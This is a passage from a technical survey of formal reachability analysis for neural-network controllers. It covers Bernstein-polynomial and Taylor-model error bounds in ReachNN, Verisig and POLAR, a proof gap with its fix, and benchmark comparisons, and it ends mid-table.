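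The last inequality holds because the average of a quantity is never larger than the square root of its average square. The fraction of heads in dⱼ flips has variance xⱼ(1 − xⱼ)/dⱼ, which is at most 1/(4dⱼ). Adding the variances of all the inputs gives

|B(x) − f(x)| ≤ (L/2) · √(Σⱼ 1/dⱼ).

Rescaling a box to the unit cube multiplies the Lipschitz constant by at most the largest width of the box. The bound for the network is therefore

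ε = (L/2) · √(Σⱼ 1/dⱼ) · maxⱼ(uⱼ − lⱼ).

For a network with L = 10, two inputs of width 0.1 and degree (3, 3), the bound is 5 × √(2/3) × 0.1 ≈ 0.41. This is weak for a polynomial with 16 terms, since a constant equal to the network's output at the centre of the box would have an error of at most 0.71 (every state in the box is within 0.071 of the centre). The bound shrinks only with the square root of the degree, so reducing it to 0.01 would take degree 5,000 in each input. For the single-neuron network the bound is 1, four times the true error. Even a range enclosure does better, because an output between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the midpoint.

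The square root also appears in *Approximation of the Koopman operator via Bernstein polynomials* (2024), which deals with a different problem in dynamical systems. Its bound covers all continuous functions. For Lipschitz functions, the bound has a factor of 3/2, compared with 1/2 in ReachNN's bound.

Güntürk and Li (2021), in *Approximation of functions with one-bit neural networks*, point to a known result that the usual Bernstein construction cannot exploit a function's higher derivatives. Smoother networks therefore help only to a limited extent. For example, the Bernstein polynomial of degree d for x² is x² + x(1 − x)/d, which differs from x² for every finite d, whereas a quadratic regression reproduces x² exactly.

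### An error bound from samples

The bound computed in advance has to hold for every function with Lipschitz constant L, and the polynomial may fit the actual network much better than that bound implies. ReachNN therefore measures the fit by dividing the box into a grid, with pⱼ cells along input j, and comparing the polynomial with the network at the centre c of every cell.

For any other state x in the cell, the difference between polynomial and network is at most

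|P(x) − P(c)| + |P(c) − κ(c)| + |κ(c) − κ(x)|.

The middle term is the measured error at the centre. The last term is at most L‖x − c‖, and x is at most half a cell diagonal away from c. If L is also a Lipschitz constant of P, the same limit applies to the leading term, and the two halves add up to one full diagonal. Taking the largest measured error over all cells gives

ε = max over centres |P(c) − κ(c)| + L · √(Σⱼ ((uⱼ − lⱼ)/pⱼ)²).

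The second part, L times the cell diagonal, is the sampling precision. As the cells get smaller, it approaches zero and the bound approaches the true largest error. For the single-neuron network, L is √2. A grid of 10 × 10 cells gives a bound of 0.45, and one of 100 × 100 cells gives 0.27, close to the true largest error of 0.25.

A user who wants a sampling precision of δ needs

pⱼ = L(uⱼ − lⱼ)√m / δ, rounded up,

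cells along input j. With L = 10, two inputs of width 0.1 and δ = 0.001, this comes to 1,415 cells per axis and about 2 million evaluations of the network and the polynomial. If the largest error at the centres were 0.01, the bound would be 0.011 instead of 0.41.

### Computing the Lipschitz constant

Both bounds are proportional to L, so a loose estimate of L makes the first weak and makes the second require more computation. Finding the smallest valid L for a network is hard, and ReachNN computes an upper limit layer by layer.

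A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds the biases and applies the activation functions. The multiplication stretches distances by at most ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. The activation functions multiply distances by at most their steepest slope, which is 1 for ReLU and tanh and 1/4 for sigmoid. Each layer therefore has Lipschitz constant ‖W‖ or ‖W‖/4, and the product of these constants over all layers is a Lipschitz constant for the network.

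Huang and colleagues tighten this by using the current box of states. The algorithm starts with that box and L = 1, and does the following for each layer:

1. It computes a range for the value that enters each activation function.
2. It finds the steepest slope that each activation function has on its range.
3. It multiplies L by the layer's resulting Lipschitz constant.
4. It computes the ranges of the layer's outputs, which it needs for the next layer.

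The slope of tanh(z) is 1 − tanh²(z), which peaks at 1 when z = 0. If every neuron in a tanh layer receives a value between 2 and 3, no slope exceeds 0.071, and the layer contributes 0.071‖W‖ instead of ‖W‖. But the formula uses the steepest slope in the whole layer, so a single neuron whose range includes 0 brings the factor back to 1. In a ReLU layer, the algorithm can drop the weights of every neuron whose input is certain to be negative, because that neuron always outputs 0.

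Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants can overestimate the network's constant because it ignores the directions in which each layer stretches its input. Suppose one layer stretches its first coordinate by 10 and shrinks its second to a tenth, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave the input unchanged, so their combined Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of their separate constants is 100. The overestimate can be large in practice. For a five-layer ReLU controller that balances a pendulum on a cart, the computed constant was 874.5. For a polynomial of degree 3 in each of the four inputs, over ranges 0.05 wide, the error bound computed in advance would be about ±25. Huang and colleagues found that the error bound for this controller grew so quickly that the analysis became useless by the tenth control step. Retraining the controller to have a smaller Lipschitz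 constant solved the problem.

### A gap in the proof of the sampling bound

The sampling bound relies on the Bernstein polynomial having the same Lipschitz constant as the network. Huang and colleagues support this by citing *Lipschitz constants for the Bernstein polynomials of a Lipschitz continuous function* (1987), in which Brown, Elliott and Paget prove that Bernstein polynomials preserve the constant for functions of one variable. This can fail for functions of several variables when distance is Euclidean.

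A counterexample is f(x) = L‖x‖ on the unit square, which has Lipschitz constant L. Its values at the corners are 0, L, L and √2·L, so the Bernstein polynomial of degree (1, 1) is

B(x) = L · (x₁ + x₂ − (2 − √2)x₁x₂).

At the origin, the polynomial's slope is L in each of the two coordinate directions, so its gradient is (L, L), which has length √2·L. The polynomial therefore rises more steeply along the diagonal than the original function does anywhere.

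A gap in a proof does not make the result wrong, but here the bound for an individual cell can fail too. Consider

f(x) = max(−‖x‖, 0.9 − ‖x − (1, 0)‖, 0.9 − ‖x − (0, 1)‖),

which has Lipschitz constant 1. Its Bernstein polynomial of degree (1, 1) is 0.9x₁ + 0.9x₂ − 1.9x₁x₂. In the cell [0, 0.04] × [0, 0.04], the error at the centre is 0.0635 and the diagonal is 0.0566, so the error should be at most 0.1201 throughout the cell. At the corner (0.04, 0.04) it is 0.1255. The bound for the whole square survives in this example, because the largest error, about 0.24, lies elsewhere. But the published proof derives the bound for the whole box from the bounds for the cells, so it does not guarantee this in general.

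The repair is simple. The slope of a Bernstein polynomial along input j is an average of the slopes of f between neighbouring grid points in that direction, and none of these exceeds L. With m inputs, the gradient has m components of size at most L, so its length is at most √m·L. Using √m·L for the polynomial and L for the network changes the sampling precision from L times the cell diagonal to

((1 + √m)/2) · L · (cell diagonal).

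The factor is 1.21 for two inputs and 1.5 for four. In the example with L = 10, the tool would need 1,708 cells per axis instead of 1,415 to keep the precision at 0.001. With a single input the factor is 1, so the correction does not affect tools such as *POLAR* that apply the bound to one neuron at a time.

ReachNN's published results are probably still right. The original argument holds whenever the computed L is at least √m times the network's true Lipschitz constant. For the two to four inputs in the experiments, that means overestimating by a factor of 1.4 to 2, and layer-by-layer products often overestimate by more. But a sound tool should not have to rely on this, and the correction has little downside.

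### What ReachNN achieved in 2019

Huang and colleagues tested ReachNN on six plants with two to four state variables. Each controller had to bring the plant into a target set after a given number of control steps. They trained four networks for each plant: one with ReLU neurons, one with sigmoid, one with tanh, and one that mixed ReLU with tanh or sigmoid. Sherlock could analyse only the ReLU networks, and Verisig, which rewrites a network as a hybrid system, only the sigmoid and tanh networks. The table gives the results for networks that at least one other tool could handle. Plant 6 is TORA.

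| Plant (inputs) | Network | ReachNN error bound | ReachNN verdict and time | Other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2) | ReLU | 0.0010 | proven, 3,184 s | Sherlock: proven, 41 s |
| 1 (2) | sigmoid | 0.0077 | proven, 779 s | Verisig: unknown |
| 1 (2) | tanh | 0.0117 | unknown | Verisig: unknown |
| 2 (2) | ReLU | 0.0091 | proven, 128 s | Sherlock: proven, 3 s |
| 2 (2) | sigmoid | 0.0200 | proven, 280 s | Verisig: unknown |
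| 2 (2) | tanh | 0.0194 | unknown | Verisig: unknown |
| 3 (2) | ReLU | 0.0205 | proven, 982 s | Sherlock: proven, 139 s |
| 3 (2) | sigmoid | 0.0061 | proven, 1,467 s | Verisig: proven, 27 s |
| 3 (2) | tanh | 0.0073 | proven, 1,481 s | Verisig: proven, 26 s |
| 4 (3) | ReLU | 0.0049 | proven, 396 s | Sherlock: proven, 19 s |
| 4 (3) | sigmoid | 0.0096 | proven, 253 s | Verisig: proven, 7 s |
| 4 (3) | tanh | 0.0096 | proven, 244 s | Verisig: proven, 7 s |
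| 5 (3) | ReLU | 0.0040 | proven, 5,487 s | Sherlock: proven, 12 s |
| 5 (3) | sigmoid | 0.0039 | "no", 8,842 s | Verisig: unknown |
| 5 (3) | tanh | 0.0039 | unknown, 7,051 s | Verisig: unknown |
| 6 (4) | ReLU | 0.0097 | proven, 7,842 s | Sherlock: proven, 33 s |
| 6 (4) | sigmoid | 0.0083 | "no", 32,499 s | Verisig: proven, 34 s |
| 6 (4) | tanh | 0.0157 | "no", 3,683 s | Verisig: proven, 35 s |

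ReachNN also proved that the system reaches the goal with four of the six mixed networks. With the mixed network for plant 1, the enclosure from a range method grew uncontrollably after 25 control steps, while ReachNN proved that the system reaches the goal at step 35.

On the networks that other tools could handle, ReachNN's advantage was small or absent. It proved the same six ReLU cases as Sherlock but took between 7 and about 460 times as long. ReachNN and Verisig each proved six of the twelve sigmoid and tanh cases. ReachNN proved two cases where Verisig's enclosure had become too wide, while Verisig proved both TORA cases, which ReachNN did not. ReachNN's "no" verdicts for TORA probably mean that its enclosure failed the test. They cannot mean that the controllers miss the goal, because Verisig proved that they reach it.

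Most of the time went into sampling, often only to bound the error of a polynomial that was already nearly exact. Huang and colleagues measured the actual error for plant 2 on its initial box, which is 0.2 wide in each direction. The error was around 10⁻¹² for the ReLU network and 10⁻⁴ for the sigmoid and tanh networks, while the proven bounds were between 0.009 and 0.02. The ReLU network is probably linear on this box, in which case a Bernstein polynomial of degree (1, 1) matches it exactly apart from rounding. The tool cannot exploit this because it uses only samples of the network and its Lipschitz constant. The bound of 0.0091 for the ReLU network therefore probably comes almost entirely from the sampling precision, which the user had limited to 0.01.

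### Sampling on a graphics processor

Every cell requires the same calculation with different numbers, which suits graphics processors. In 2020 Fan, Huang and colleagues released ReachNN\*, which uses the machine learning library TensorFlow to run the sampling on a graphics processor. Their desktop had the same type of main processor as before, plus an NVIDIA GeForce RTX 2060, a consumer graphics card.

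The new version was 7 to 422 times as fast as the old one. The analysis of TORA with a sigmoid controller fell from 9 hours to 77 seconds, and that of plant 1 with a ReLU controller from 53 minutes to 26 seconds. The two largest speedups, 422 and 334 times, were on TORA runs that still ended in "no". TORA with a ReLU controller ran only 7 times as fast and took 19 minutes, compared with Sherlock's 33 seconds in the earlier tests. Faster sampling does not change the formula for the error bound, so it helps only with cases that were slow or where the user now has time for a finer grid. For cases that failed because the bound was too wide, ReachNN\* offers the option of retraining the controller.

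### Why the approach stalls beyond a few inputs

A graphics processor speeds up the sampling, but the number of samples still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The table continues the example with L = 10, ranges 0.1 wide and a sampling precision of 0.001, using the original formula. The last two columns compare the number of terms in a Bernstein polynomial of degree 3 in each input with the number in a regression polynomial of total degree 2.

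| Inputs | Cells per axis | Cells in total | Bernstein terms | Regression terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,415 | 2.0 million | 16 | 6 |
| 3 | 1,733 | 5.2 billion | 64 | 10 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 256 | 15 |
| 6 | 2,450 | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | 4,096 | 28 |

At a billion evaluations per second, the six-input case would take almost 7,000 years for a single control step. Relaxing the precision to 0.1 reduces the number of cells to 244 million, but an error of 0.1 in the control input is often too large to prove anything. Dividing the box into smaller boxes reduces the total only if the network has a smaller Lipschitz constant on some of them, because the required cell size depends only on L, the precision and the number of inputs.

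The polynomial's total degree can also exceed the order of the solver's Taylor models. With six inputs and degree 3 in each, its highest term has total degree 18, whereas Huang and colleagues ran Flow\* with Taylor models of order 5 to 12. The product rule moves all terms above the chosen order into the remainder, so the solver would discard part of the polynomial obtained by sampling. Lowering the degree to 1 in each input, as in the TORA runs, keeps the polynomial small, but it then cannot follow the network's curvature along any single input.

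Sherlock does not need to fill a grid of samples, and it could analyse its 17-variable benchmark, a quadrotor, over 10 seconds. The small starting ranges made that test easier, since eight of the variables started at exact values and the other nine in ranges at most 0.01 wide. Sherlock's difficulty is the integer program, because every neuron that could be either on or off adds a 0/1 variable, which can double the number of combinations. On a benchmark whose network had two layers and 500 neurons in total, the error computation took 93% of the time, although the whole analysis still finished in under a minute.

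## Passing a Taylor model through the network layer by layer

A tool can compute a Taylor model of the control input by passing the Taylor model of the state through the network one layer at a time. This avoids fitting one polynomial to the whole network, which requires either a dense grid of samples or a large optimisation problem.

### The algorithm

The procedure starts with a Taylor model p + I for each network input, where p is a polynomial in the initial-state variables. *POLAR* sets it out in a general form that fits most tools of this kind. For each layer, the tool does the following:

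1. It applies the weights and biases to the incoming Taylor models. Each neuron's input becomes a new Taylor model.
2. It computes an interval [l, h] that contains all values of that Taylor model.
3. It chooses a one-variable polynomial q for the activation function and an interval J that contains the error of q everywhere on [l, h].
4. It substitutes the Taylor model from step 1 for the variable of q and adds J to the remainder.
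5. It drops all terms above the chosen order and adds their range to the remainder.

The results are the inputs of the next layer. Step 2 makes the composition sound, since q is only valid on the range for which J was computed. It is also the only step where the tool reduces a neuron's input to a plain range. The tool uses this range only to choose q and J, so the polynomial passed to the next layer still depends on the initial state.

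Truncation is unavoidable because composition multiplies degrees. Replacing each activation function with a cubic produces terms of degree 27 after three layers, even when the state is a linear function of the initial state.

### What the cost depends on

The amount of computation depends on the number of weights and neurons and on the number of terms in each polynomial. The order and the number of initial-state variables determine the number of terms. No step evaluates the network on a grid.

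*POLAR* uses a spacecraft-style attitude controller as a benchmark. A network of that size has six inputs, three hidden layers of 64 neurons and three outputs, with 8,768 weights in total. An order-3 polynomial in six variables has at most 84 terms, so applying the weights takes about 740,000 multiplications. Evaluating a cubic at a Taylor model takes two polynomial multiplications, each with at most 84 × 84 products of terms, so the 192 hidden neurons add at most about 2.7 million more multiplications. Bounding the ranges and remainders adds some more work. For comparison, the sampling example with six inputs needed 2.2 × 10²⁰ grid cells.

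The number of terms still grows quickly. With 12 state variables, an order-3 polynomial has up to 455 terms and an order-4 polynomial up to 1,820. Multiplying two order-4 polynomials can take 3.3 million products for a single neuron. Shen and Chou consider that high-order Taylor models require too much computation for large networks, both because of this growth and because such polynomials do not fit well into the fixed-size matrix operations that graphics processors handle best.

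The relevant dimension is the number of initial-state variables, which can be much smaller than the number of network inputs. One benchmark is a small racing car whose controller reads 21 laser distance measurements. A grid over 21 inputs is infeasible, but every measurement is a function of the car's position and heading. The tool can therefore compute a Taylor model for each measurement in the few initial-state variables, which also preserves the dependencies between measurements.

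### Derivatives of sigmoid and tanh

For a smooth activation function σ, the usual choice of q is the Taylor polynomial around the midpoint c of the range [l, h]. At order k it is

q(z) = σ(c) + σ′(c)(z − c) + … + σ⁽ᵏ⁾(c)(z − c)ᵏ / k!

This requires derivatives, and for sigmoid and tanh they follow from a simple recurrence. Write s for sigmoid(z). Its derivative is s′ = s(1 − s), a polynomial in s. By the chain rule, differentiating any polynomial P(s) with respect to z gives P′(s)·s(1 − s), which is again a polynomial in s. The next derivatives are therefore

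- s″ = s(1 − s)(1 − 2s),
- s‴ = s(1 − s)(1 − 6s + 6s²),
- s⁗ = s(1 − s)(1 − 2s)(1 − 12s + 12s²).

The same works for t = tanh(z), where t′ = 1 − t². If one derivative is the polynomial P(t), the next is P′(t)·(1 − t²), so t″ = −2t(1 − t²), t‴ = (1 − t²)(6t² − 2) and t⁗ = 8t(1 − t²)(2 − 3t²). The tool needs to evaluate the exponential only once per neuron, to find s or t at the midpoint. *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2021) points out that the coefficients correspond to the Eulerian numbers from combinatorics, so a program can store them in a table.

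Taylor's theorem in Lagrange's form gives the error. For every z in the range there is a point ξ between c and z such that

σ(z) − q(z) = σ⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾(ξ)(z − c)ᵏ⁺¹ / (k + 1)!

The point ξ is unknown but lies in [l, h]. If M is an upper bound on |σ⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾| over this interval and r is half the interval's width, the absolute error is at most E = M·rᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1)!, so the error interval J can be [−E, E].

Interval arithmetic applied directly to the formula for a derivative can badly overestimate M because it treats every occurrence of s as a separate quantity. Ivanov and colleagues instead find the points where the derivative has a local maximum or minimum, and compare its values there with those at the ends of the range. The local maxima and minima occur at the same points for every neuron, so the program can compute them in advance.

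### A controller with one neuron

As an example, the controller is u = 2 − 4·sigmoid(2x) with x in [−0.5, 0.5], and x = 0.5a with a in [−1, 1]. The neuron has weight 2 and no bias, so its input is z = 2x = a, with range [−1, 1] and midpoint 0.

At z = 0, s is 1/2 and the first three derivatives are 1/4, 0 and −1/8. The order-3 polynomial is therefore

q(z) = 1/2 + z/4 − z³/48.

The remainder depends on the fourth derivative. Its largest size on [−1, 1] is 0.1277, which it reaches at z ≈ ±0.84. Since r = 1, the sigmoid's error is at most 0.1277/24 ≈ 0.0053. The output layer multiplies everything by −4 and adds 2:

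u = −a + a³/12 + [−0.0213, 0.0213], or in terms of x, u = −2x + (2/3)x³ + [−0.0213, 0.0213].

The true error is easy to find here because tanh(x) = 2·sigmoid(2x) − 1, which makes the controller equal to −2·tanh(x). The controller and the polynomial differ most at the ends of the range. At x = 0.5 the controller outputs −0.9242 and the polynomial gives −0.9167, a difference of 0.0076. The proven remainder is 2.8 times as large as necessary, partly because the bound combines the largest fourth derivative, near z = ±0.84, with the largest distance from the midpoint, at z = ±1.

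The polynomial still captures most of the controller's behaviour. A range enclosure of u would be 1.85 wide, while the remainder is 0.043 wide. Bounding M by plain interval arithmetic on the formula for s⁗ would have given a remainder of ±0.28 instead of ±0.0213.

The table repeats the calculation for other orders.

| Order | Polynomial | Proven remainder | Largest true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2x | ±0.182 | 0.076 |
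| 2 | −2x | ±0.083 | 0.076 |
| 3 | −2x + (2/3)x³ | ±0.0213 | 0.0076 |
| 4 | −2x + (2/3)x³ | ±0.0083 | 0.0076 |
| 5 | −2x + (2/3)x³ − (4/15)x⁵ | ±0.0023 | 0.0008 |

Going from order 3 to order 4 cuts the remainder by more than half. It leaves the polynomial unchanged because the range is centred on 0, where the fourth derivative is zero. For a neuron with a different midpoint, order 4 adds a new term.

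Narrowing the input range helps even more than raising the order. Halving the range of x reduces the order-3 remainder by a factor of almost 20, to about ±0.0011. In an example from Ivanov and colleagues, a neuron's input range is only 0.18 wide, and an order-2 expansion has an error below 0.00002. Xie and Alanwar show that, for a sigmoid centred at 0, raising the order eventually increases the error if the range's half-width exceeds π.

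### What happens to an incoming remainder

The example so far assumed that the state has no remainder, which is true only in the first control step. If instead x = 0.5a + [−0.01, 0.01], the neuron's input is a + [−0.02, 0.02], and its range grows to [−1.02, 1.02]. The Lagrange remainder of u rises from ±0.0213 to ±0.0230.

The incoming remainder also passes through the polynomial −z + z³/12. The linear term contributes ±0.02, and the cubic term contributes another ±0.0051 by the product rule for Taylor models. This brings the total remainder of u to ±0.048.

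The controller's slope is never steeper than 2, so an error of 0.01 in x can change u by at most 0.02. The rules give a bound of 0.0251 because interval arithmetic adds the sizes of the changes in the linear and cubic terms, even though those changes have opposite signs and partly cancel.

A loss of this kind occurs in every neuron. For an order-2 expansion at c, let p + I be the Taylor model of the neuron's input and B(p − c) an interval containing all values of p − c. The neuron's output has the remainder

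σ′(c)·I + (σ″(c)/2)·(2·B(p − c)·I + I²) + J,

plus the range of any terms that the tool truncates. A wide polynomial therefore amplifies the old remainder as well as increasing J.

The weighted sums add to the growth. A neuron with weights wⱼ turns incoming remainders of ±rⱼ into ±Σ|wⱼ|rⱼ. With 64 inputs, weights of size 0.2 and equal remainders, the remainder grows by a factor of 12.8. After the activation function, the factor can still be as high as 12.8 for tanh and 3.2 for sigmoid. In the actual network, errors with opposite signs would often cancel, especially if they come from the same earlier neuron, but the intervals record only their sizes.

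### From differential equations to Taylor models

The first version of Verisig did not use Taylor expansions for the neurons. It relied on the fact that sigmoid solves a differential equation. For a fixed input z, let g(t) = sigmoid(t·z). Then

g(0) = 1/2, g′ = z·g(1 − g), g(1) = sigmoid(z).

To enclose a neuron's output, the tool started g at 1/2 and used Flow\* to follow the equation from t = 0 to t = 1. This t is separate from the plant's time, which does not advance while the network computes. The tool modeled each layer as one mode of a hybrid system and encoded the weights in the jumps between modes. The approach needed no new software for the network, but Flow\* had to solve a differential equation for every neuron at every control step.

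Ivanov and colleagues replaced these equations with Taylor expansions and Lagrange remainders. This made the analysis roughly ten times as fast on most benchmarks. For Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must gather momentum to climb a hill, most run times fell from more than 10 minutes to about half a minute. For a cruise control system that keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, they fell from over 9 hours to about 25 minutes. The remainders of the network's output also became much smaller. The running time grew linearly with the number of layers, which ranged from 2 to 10, and faster than linearly with the number of neurons per layer.

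Ivanov and colleagues also tested an integer program for sigmoid networks, similar to Sherlock's for ReLU networks. It enclosed each sigmoid between piecewise linear functions with about 100 pieces, which left an error of around 0.0001 per neuron. On small networks with narrow input ranges, it took about as long as the Taylor model method. On the cruise controller, most of the integer programs ran for more than an hour, and the researchers stopped some after 24 hours. Where the programs finished, their error was about ten times that of the Taylor models. The Taylor model method's running time stayed nearly the same as the initial set grew, although its remainders changed.

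### Preconditioning between the layers

Later in 2021, *Verisig 2.0*, by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, used preconditioning and shrink wrapping, two techniques from the analysis of differential equations, to limit the growth of the remainders.

The tool preconditions the Taylor model in every layer, after applying the weights and before applying the activation functions. It uses the QR variant, computing the activation functions' polynomials in rotated coordinates. It then substitutes the rest of the Taylor model back in, which gives a polynomial in the original variables again. Leaving the layers as a chain of separate Taylor models would avoid this substitution, but according to Ivanov and colleagues, most of the variation would then end up in the first model of the chain, and preconditioning would achieve little after the first layer.

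Shrink wrapping acts on the plant's state. When the remainder exceeds both 10⁻⁶ and 1% of the Taylor model's total range, the tool replaces the whole Taylor model with one that has no remainder. The published formula is simpler than the versions for differential equations: it encloses the state in a box and describes the box with one new variable per state variable.

Replacing the state's Taylor model with a box in fresh variables discards the links between the current state variables, so it is a form of deliberate wrapping. But the next control input will be a polynomial in the same fresh variables as the state, which preserves the dependency between state and input from then on. The replacement is worthwhile if the remainder would otherwise have grown by more than the error the box adds. Ivanov and colleagues warn that doing it too often makes the enclosure worse.

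Each neuron in a layer depends only on the previous layer, so Verisig 2.0 can also process a layer's neurons in parallel. The table shows some of the running times in seconds. Plants 1 and 5 are from the ReachNN tests, and "Verisig" is the earlier tool, which has no preconditioning or shrink wrapping.

| Benchmark | Hidden layers | Verisig | Verisig 2.0, one core | Verisig 2.0, 40 cores | ReachNN\* |
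|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant 1, sigmoid | 2 × 20 | unknown | 49 | 40 | 69 |
| Plant 5, sigmoid | 3 × 100 | 1,063 | 196 | 51 | 31 |
| TORA, sigmoid | 3 × 20 | 136 | 83 | 50 | 13,402 |
| Cruise control, tanh | 3 × 20 | unknown | 1,512 | 529 | crashed |
| Mountain Car, sigmoid | 2 × 16 | 33 | 52 | 48 | not applicable |
| Mountain Car, sigmoid | 2 × 200 | unknown | 4,311 | 1,241 | not applicable |
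| Racing car, tanh | 2 × 64 | 52,021 | 3,654 | 3,411 | not applicable |

Verisig 2.0 settled 16 of 17 cases, compared with 11 for the earlier tool. In one of the 16, plant 5 with a sigmoid network, the system apparently misses its goal. The reported speedups of up to 21 times over Verisig and 268 times over ReachNN\* use all 40 cores. On one core, the speedups for the same two cases are about 5 and 161 times. The large gap on TORA is mainly due to the time it takes to sample four inputs.

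The cases that only Verisig 2.0 could settle are better evidence for preconditioning and shrink wrapping than the running times are, because settling those cases depended on the size of the remainders. But Ivanov and colleagues did not test the two techniques separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

### Why the remainders still exploded

Ivanov and colleagues found that the remainder of the car's position in Mountain Car grew considerably faster with larger networks. They cautioned that the growth rate also depends on the size and shape of the true reachable set, which differs between controllers.

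The result was clearer on larger plants. *POLAR* compared its own tool with Verisig 2.0 on the six-state attitude controller and a 12-state quadrotor, both using sigmoid networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. On the attitude controller, Verisig 2.0 crashed after a few control steps as its remainders exploded. On the quadrotor, it took more than five hours for three control steps, and in the fourth the remainders of the network's output reached 10¹⁵. In a later comparison by Wang and colleagues, it failed on the quadrotor after about five hours, during the first control step. The developers of a competing tool ran both comparisons, but the failures are so large that different settings probably don't explain them.

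A remainder can reach 10¹⁵ even though a sigmoid's output always lies between 0 and 1, because the Lagrange bound does not use that range. For an order-3 expansion on [−r, r], the bound is about 0.0053r⁴, which is smaller than r as long as r is below about 5.7. Above that, the bound can grow with each layer. With r = 10, it is 53. If the next neuron's input has a half-width of 53, its bound is about 43,000, and one layer later the bound is about 2 × 10¹⁶. This growth probably explains the quadrotor result. A tool could stop it by replacing the affected neuron's output with the constant 0.5 and a remainder of ±0.5, which would lose the dependency on the inputs but keep the bound finite.

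Preconditioning cannot prevent the remainders from growing rapidly because it only changes the coordinates in which the tool computes the polynomials. The remainders are still intervals, and the tool still adds up their sizes in every weighted sum. Shrink wrapping comes too late if the remainder grows rapidly within a single pass through the network. *POLAR* also identifies the composition of Taylor models as a frequent source of overestimation, even when both techniques are used.

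The same problem arises outside neural networks. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) analyses controllers that choose each input by running a few steps of gradient descent. Each gradient step is a long formula, much like a layer, and in one example the gradient for a single input is a fraction with 31,158 terms in the numerator. Remainders again accumulate along the chain of Taylor models. To limit this, Le and colleagues use a form of shrink wrapping that treats the plant's state and the controller's variables separately, and symbolic remainders for the gradient steps.

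### The two limits that POLAR set out to remove

*POLAR* names two limits, the growth of remainders and the kink in ReLU at 0. If a neuron's input range lies entirely on one side of 0, ReLU equals either 0 or its input over the whole range, so the Taylor model passes through without added error. If the range includes 0, Taylor's theorem gives no error bound. Verisig 2.0 therefore handles only sigmoid and tanh networks.

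Huang and colleagues had raised this objection in 2019 as a reason to prefer Bernstein polynomials for the whole network. Their other objection, that Taylor models have no theoretical upper bound on the error, is weaker. The Lagrange formula gives a proven bound for each neuron once its input range is known, and the rules for Taylor models combine these into a proven bound for the network. However, there is no formula for predicting the final remainder before the computation starts.

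Ivanov and colleagues suggested replacing ReLU with a smooth function such as Swish, z·sigmoid(βz), and expanding that. To be sound for the original network, the tool would have to add the difference between the two functions, which is at most about 0.28/β, to the remainder. A larger β reduces this difference but sharpens the bend at 0 and increases the higher derivatives, so the Lagrange remainder grows. A polynomial built from the values of ReLU itself avoids this trade-off.

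## Bernstein polynomials for single neurons, including ReLU

POLAR uses the Bernstein formula to build a polynomial for one neuron at a time, whereas Huang and colleagues had applied the formula to the whole network. An activation function has a single input, so the samples lie along a line instead of on a multidimensional grid.

### A line of samples

Let [a, b] be the range of values that enter the neuron. The Bernstein polynomial of degree k for the activation function σ is

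p(z) = Σ σ(a + i(b − a)/k) · C(k, i) · ((z − a)/(b − a))^i · ((b − z)/(b − a))^(k−i),

where i runs from 0 to k. The formula uses k + 1 values of σ and no derivatives, so σ only has to be continuous.

POLAR bounds the error using ReachNN's sampling method. With [a, b] divided into m equal cells, the bound is the largest error at the cell centres plus L(b − a)/m, where L is a Lipschitz constant of σ on [a, b].

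The number of samples no longer depends on the number of state variables. A sigmoid has slope at most 1/4, so a range 2 wide needs 500 samples for a sampling precision of 0.001. If every range is 2 wide, the six-input attitude controller with 192 hidden neurons needs 96,000 samples, a tiny fraction of what a grid over six inputs requires. This comparison slightly overstates the new method's advantage, because neuron errors accumulate toward the output and each neuron may need a finer precision than the network as a whole.

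### ReLU without samples

Sampling also works for ReLU, but it gives a wider remainder than necessary. On [−1, 1] with degree 2, the formula uses the values 0, 0 and 1 and gives

p(z) = (1 + z)²/4.

The polynomial differs from ReLU by at most 0.25. With 100 samples, the provable remainder is ±0.265. Half of that interval is unnecessary because p never lies below ReLU. POLAR-Express, the 2023 successor by Wang and colleagues, uses this fact in a special rule for ReLU. If the range contains 0, the output is p(z) − p(0)/2 with the remainder [−p(0)/2, p(0)/2]; otherwise, ReLU needs no approximation.

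The remainder depends on two facts about the gap p(z) − ReLU(z).

**The gap is never negative.** By the coin-flip interpretation, p(z) is the average of ReLU(K), where K is a random grid point with mean z. ReLU is convex, meaning that a line segment between two points on its graph never goes below the graph. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function's values is at least its value at the average, so p(z) ≥ ReLU(z).

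**The gap is largest at the kink, where it equals p(0).** The slope of p is an average of ReLU's slopes between neighbouring grid points, so it lies between 0 and 1. As z increases, the gap therefore cannot fall to the left of 0, where it equals p(z), and cannot rise to the right, where it equals p(z) − z.

The polynomial p agrees with ReLU at both ends of the range, so the gap between them takes every value from 0 to p(0). ReLU(z) therefore lies in p(z) + [−p(0), 0], and no narrower remainder is valid for this polynomial. Lowering p by p(0)/2 centres the remainder at zero without changing its width, which can give tighter bounds in later products. For example, multiplying [−ε, 0] by a polynomial with range [−2, 2] gives [−2ε, 2ε], while the centred interval [−ε/2, ε/2] gives [−ε, ε].

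The single-neuron network ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) shows the difference from ReachNN. With x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5a and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5b, where a and b are now the initial-state variables, the neuron's input is z = 0.5a + 0.5b, with range [−1, 1]. Degree 2 gives

u = 0.125 + 0.25a + 0.25b + (a + b)²/16 + [−0.125, 0.125].

ReachNN's remainder bound was ±0.27 after 10,000 samples, while the bound here is ±0.125 and uses no samples. The difference is mostly due to centring, which ReachNN could also have used in this case because the whole network is convex. A single ReLU is always convex, but networks with several layers usually are not.

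Wang and colleagues note that the same approach works for any function that is convex or concave on the range. A sigmoid neuron qualifies if its input stays on one side of 0, but the tool would still have to search for the largest gap because its location is no longer known. POLAR-Express applies the rule only to ReLU.

### How the remainder shrinks with the degree

On [−1, 1], p(0) = C(k, k/2)/2^(k+1) for even degree k. The table also shows the smallest remainder that any polynomial of the same degree can achieve.

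| Degree | p(0) | Centred remainder | Best possible remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | ±0.25 | ±0.25 |
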